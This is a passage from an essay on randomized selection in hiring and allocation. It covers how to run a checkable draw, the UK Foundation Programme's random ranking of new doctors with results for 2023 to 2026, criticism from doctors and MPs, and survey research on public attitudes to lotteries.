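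A dishonest manager has three easy ways to rig a draw. The first is to add or remove names at the last minute. The second is to run a fair program repeatedly and keep the result he likes. If his nephew has a one-in-twenty chance in each draw, the nephew's chance of winning at least once is better than even after 14 runs and about 90 percent after 45. The third is to announce a result without drawing. To prevent these, the firm needs a fixed list, a source of randomness it cannot control, and a record that lets others repeat the calculation.

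The law firm could do it like this:

1. It closes the list of people who passed the drafting test, gives each a number from 1 to 60, and publishes the numbers without the names.
2. It announces that it will use next Saturday's state lottery results, and publishes the formula that will turn them into an order.
3. On Saturday, it combines the lottery results with each applicant's number and puts them through a hash function, a standard formula that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
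4. It sorts the applicants by these numbers and offers jobs to the first three. If someone declines, the offer goes to the fourth.

Any applicant can repeat the last two steps at home. An outside auditor should also check which applicant holds each number, because the firm could have given someone two numbers or let an unqualified friend onto the list. *Screening with tolls and damages* notes that people who lose a draw may illegally enter again through relatives or other proxies. The auditor should also look at who failed the test, since a manager who can't rig the draw may try to manipulate who qualifies for it.

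A weighted lottery also needs a record of each person's chance of being selected. Goldberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rule for their Clipped Linear Lottery is easy to explain.

Statistical tests can detect only crude cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have relatives in a fire department. A fair draw of 100 people would include about five of them, and fewer than one in a thousand such draws would include 15 or more. But if a manager secretly added one nephew, the result would look normal.

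### How the UK places new doctors

The UK uses random numbers to decide where new doctors go for the Foundation Programme, the first two years of work after medical school. Until 2023, it ranked them by their results at medical school and a situational judgment test of how they would respond to problems at work. White candidates scored significantly higher on the test than minority candidates, and medical schools did not assess students by a common standard.

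In 2023, officials proposed giving each doctor a computer-generated rank instead, and 66 percent of more than 14,500 responses to a consultation favored the change. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that the Medical Schools Council, all four UK governments and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, backed it. The new method began in 2024.

The UK Foundation Programme Office's *Allocation to a Foundation School* explains the procedure. Doctors list the country's 18 regions, called foundation schools, in order of preference. After the lists close, a computer gives each doctor a random rank and goes through them twice in rank order. On the first pass, it gives each doctor their first choice if a place is left and skips them if not. On the second pass, it gives each skipped doctor their highest choice that still has room.

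Suppose London, Severn and Trent have one place each. Priya has the best rank, Tom the second and Grace the third. Priya and Tom both want London most, then Severn, then Trent. Grace wants Severn most and Trent least. On the first pass, Priya gets London and Grace gets Severn, so Tom gets Trent, his last choice. With a single pass, Tom would have got Severn and Grace would have got Trent. Two passes therefore give two people their first choice instead of one, but they also give Tom a reason to list his choices tactically, since he would have got Severn by putting it first.

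The national results in the UK Foundation Programme Office's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) show a similar trade-off in the first year.

| Percentage of doctors who got | 2023 (by performance) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their first choice | 71.0 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| One of their top three | 90.1 | 87.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| One of their top five | 95.0 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 94.9 |

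From 2017 to 2022, under the old system, between 74 and 78 percent of doctors got their first choice, so the 2024 result was ordinary. The government compares 71 percent in 2023 with 82 percent in 2026, but 2023 was an unusually bad year.

The random ranks also did not cause the later improvement. The first pass fills as many first choices as there are places for, whatever order the computer takes people in. According to the UK Foundation Programme Office's *First preference ratios* (2026), five regions in 2024 had a combined 2,385 more first choices than places. At most 75.4 percent of the 9,702 doctors could therefore get their first choice, and 75.4 percent did. If the computer had gone through the same lists in order of exam results, a different but equally large group of doctors would have got their first choice.

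The rate rose in 2025 mainly because fewer doctors listed London first (2,200, down from 2,610) and London had more places (1,238, up from 1,080). Some doctors may have avoided London for tactical reasons, as Tom should have done with his first choice, but these figures can't show how many. In 2026, the number who listed London first went back up to 2,553.

The 2026 figure is also not quite comparable with earlier ones. That year, the Medical Training (Prioritisation) Act gave priority to graduates from the UK, Ireland, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland (Smyth 2026, *Medicine*, a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question). All 10,810 doctors placed in March 2026 were in the priority group, and another 738 went onto a reserve list, according to the UK Foundation Programme Office's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*. Counting those 738 as not getting their first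 choice lowers the rate from 82 to 77 percent.

Doctors with priority have all met the same minimum, a medical degree, and there is a post for each of them, so the draw decides only where they work. We can therefore learn little from their experience about how people would react to losing a job in a draw.

Doctors without priority could face something much closer to a hiring lottery. The UK Foundation Programme Office's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* gives an example with 1,200 posts, 1,000 doctors with priority and 500 without. The 200 non-priority doctors with the best random ranks would get posts, and the other 300 would join the reserve list. Each of the 500 would have a 40 percent chance of a post at that stage, whatever their results at medical school.

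### Doctors' objections

Skan, Saini and Armstrong (2024), in *Out of the frying pan and into the fire*, accept that the old test was flawed and stressful but object to ignoring merit. Higher scores on both parts of the old ranking were associated with better odds of passing foundation training. They worry that students who only need to pass will stop trying to excel. They also point out that the officials' own modeling predicted slightly fewer doctors would get one of their top three regions, 89.6 percent instead of 90.4.

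The BMA turned against the system soon after backing it. Many of its complaints are about how the system uses the random ranks. A doctor keeps the same rank when the computer assigns a region, then a group of posts within it, and then a particular post. One doctor in five is therefore in the bottom fifth at all three stages, compared with one in 125 if there were a fresh draw each time. In *UK Foundation Programme recruitment*, the BMA proposed new or reversed ranks at each stage and a national system for swapping posts. It also wanted the computer to give more people one of their top five regions, even if fewer got their first choice.

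When two doctors ask to stay together as a couple, both get the worse of their two ranks, so they have a one-in-four chance of being in the top half, compared with one in two for a doctor applying alone. If no region has room for both, the computer breaks the link and starts again.

Opposition was stronger when officials extended the random ranks to specialized posts that include research, teaching or leadership. The BMA's *One year on* (2025) describes a "considerable backlash" from students and academics in 2024. England then went back to selecting people for a third of these posts, while Scotland and Northern Ireland kept some academic review for all of them. The union argues, much as in the case for ranking surgeons, that applicants should be assessed for an unusual aptitude when a post needs one.

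Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors' Foundation Programme* (2026) reproduces the April 22, 2026 debate on the system among Members of Parliament. Peter Prinsley, a Labour MP and surgeon, said "Random is not fair" and argued that fairness should reward merit and respond to need. He described a student who came top of all of Cambridge University, was offered a post in Northern Ireland, and left medicine for consulting. He also thought the high first-choice rate partly reflected students lowering their ambitions. Ayoub Khan, an independent MP, was astonished that nobody could appeal, even in exceptional circumstances. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP and pediatrician, wanted doctors to compete for posts, as they had for medical school.

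Stephen Kinnock, the minister who replied, denied that the system was random, pointing out that most doctors got the region they had put first. His argument is fair for doctors who want to go to Trent, which had more places than first choices. But London had places for fewer than half of the doctors who put it first in 2026, and chance decided which of them got one.

Prinsley would have medical schools place their own graduates for the first year, because they know who has children, a partner or a health problem. That would help people whose needs a computer doesn't take into account, but it would also give a lot of discretion to staff who may have favorites. The government has taken a smaller step in the same direction by promising more local placements for trainees from disadvantaged backgrounds. NHS England, which runs England's health service, is also reviewing the random ranks. In *Doctors*,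 another ministerial answer, Smyth (2026) gave no date for the result, and the method stays the same for 2027.

The British system meets one standard for a checkable draw by producing the ranks only after the preference lists have closed, so nobody can choose regions with a rank in mind. But the Foundation Programme Office never tells doctors their ranks, so a doctor placed in her eighteenth choice cannot check whether it was bad luck. Publishing the ranks under anonymous numbers would cost very little.

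### What people think of lotteries

The best survey evidence from people whose working lives have been affected by a draw comes from these doctors. *UK foundation doctors' perceptions of preference informed allocation*, published in January 2026, surveyed 1,340 doctors in the first group to get random ranks. On a five-point scale, the typical response was 2 (disagree) on whether the system was equitable and 4 (agree) on whether they were pleased not to have taken the old test. In their comments, many complained of losing control and wanted merit to play at least some role.

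Only 14 percent of those invited answered, but disappointed people do not seem to have been more likely to reply, since 75.2 percent of respondents had got their first choice, almost exactly the national figure. Most of these critics had therefore done well under the system. White, younger and UK-trained doctors liked the system less than minority, older and international ones. This partly fits the groups' interests, since white candidates had done better on the old test.

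Two-thirds of responses had supported the same system in the consultation a year earlier. The respondents were different, but so were the questions. The consultation asked people to choose between random ranks and an unpopular exam, while the survey asked whether random ranks were fair. An employer asking staff or applicants about a lottery could likewise get very different answers depending on whether it mentions what the lottery would replace.

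In *Casting Lots for College?*, Zwick (2007) cites a 1999 national survey of 2,100 American adults in which 83 percent rejected lotteries for college places. She also cites a College Board report that colleges had experimented with lotteries decades earlier and given them up after strong applicants lost to weaker ones from the same high school. Classmates know one another's grades, so they could see when a stronger applicant had lost. Job applicants usually don't know who else applied, which might make a hiring lottery easier to accept, though colleagues competing for a promotion would know.

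The survey is old and is about college rather than work, but the 83 percent majority suggests that many people think effort above the minimum should count. Zwick adds that treating everyone above a threshold as interchangeable needs a justification, like any other rule.

Recent research on hiring is more encouraging but less direct. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency: 26 of its staff, nine jobseekers and representatives of five employers. Most thought candidates had to be qualified before any other question of fairness arose. Kaya and Bogers combined their views into a definition of fairness under which all qualified candidates should have the same probability of an outcome such as being contacted about a job.

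Taken literally, that definition calls for a lottery above a minimum, though the interviewees were mostly thinking of age, sex and origin, and many might still want the agency to contact the most skilled people first. One jobseeker thought choosing at random was easier if hundreds of people were qualified and the employer could interview only ten, but if only five were qualified, he thought the employer should interview them all. An employee of the agency said that recruiters find 30 qualified people on the first page of search results and never reach equally qualified people on the second. Shuffling the qualified candidates would give those on the second page a chance, and few people would object if the original order meant little.

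Several jobseekers also said that fairness included a decent rejection with reasons. A lottery makes this easier in one way, because the firm can honestly tell someone that she was good enough but unlucky. She may find that less insulting than hearing that others were better, or more frustrating because she can do nothing about it. Nobody seems to have tested this with real job applicants.

An employer should probably not rely on assurances that its draw is fair. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment on hiring decisions with nearly 250 people. The researchers advise managers not to try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe them and may resent the attempt. If people react to lotteries the same way, the law firm would do better to send the 57 applicants who lost their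 places in the draw and the formula, so that they can check the result.
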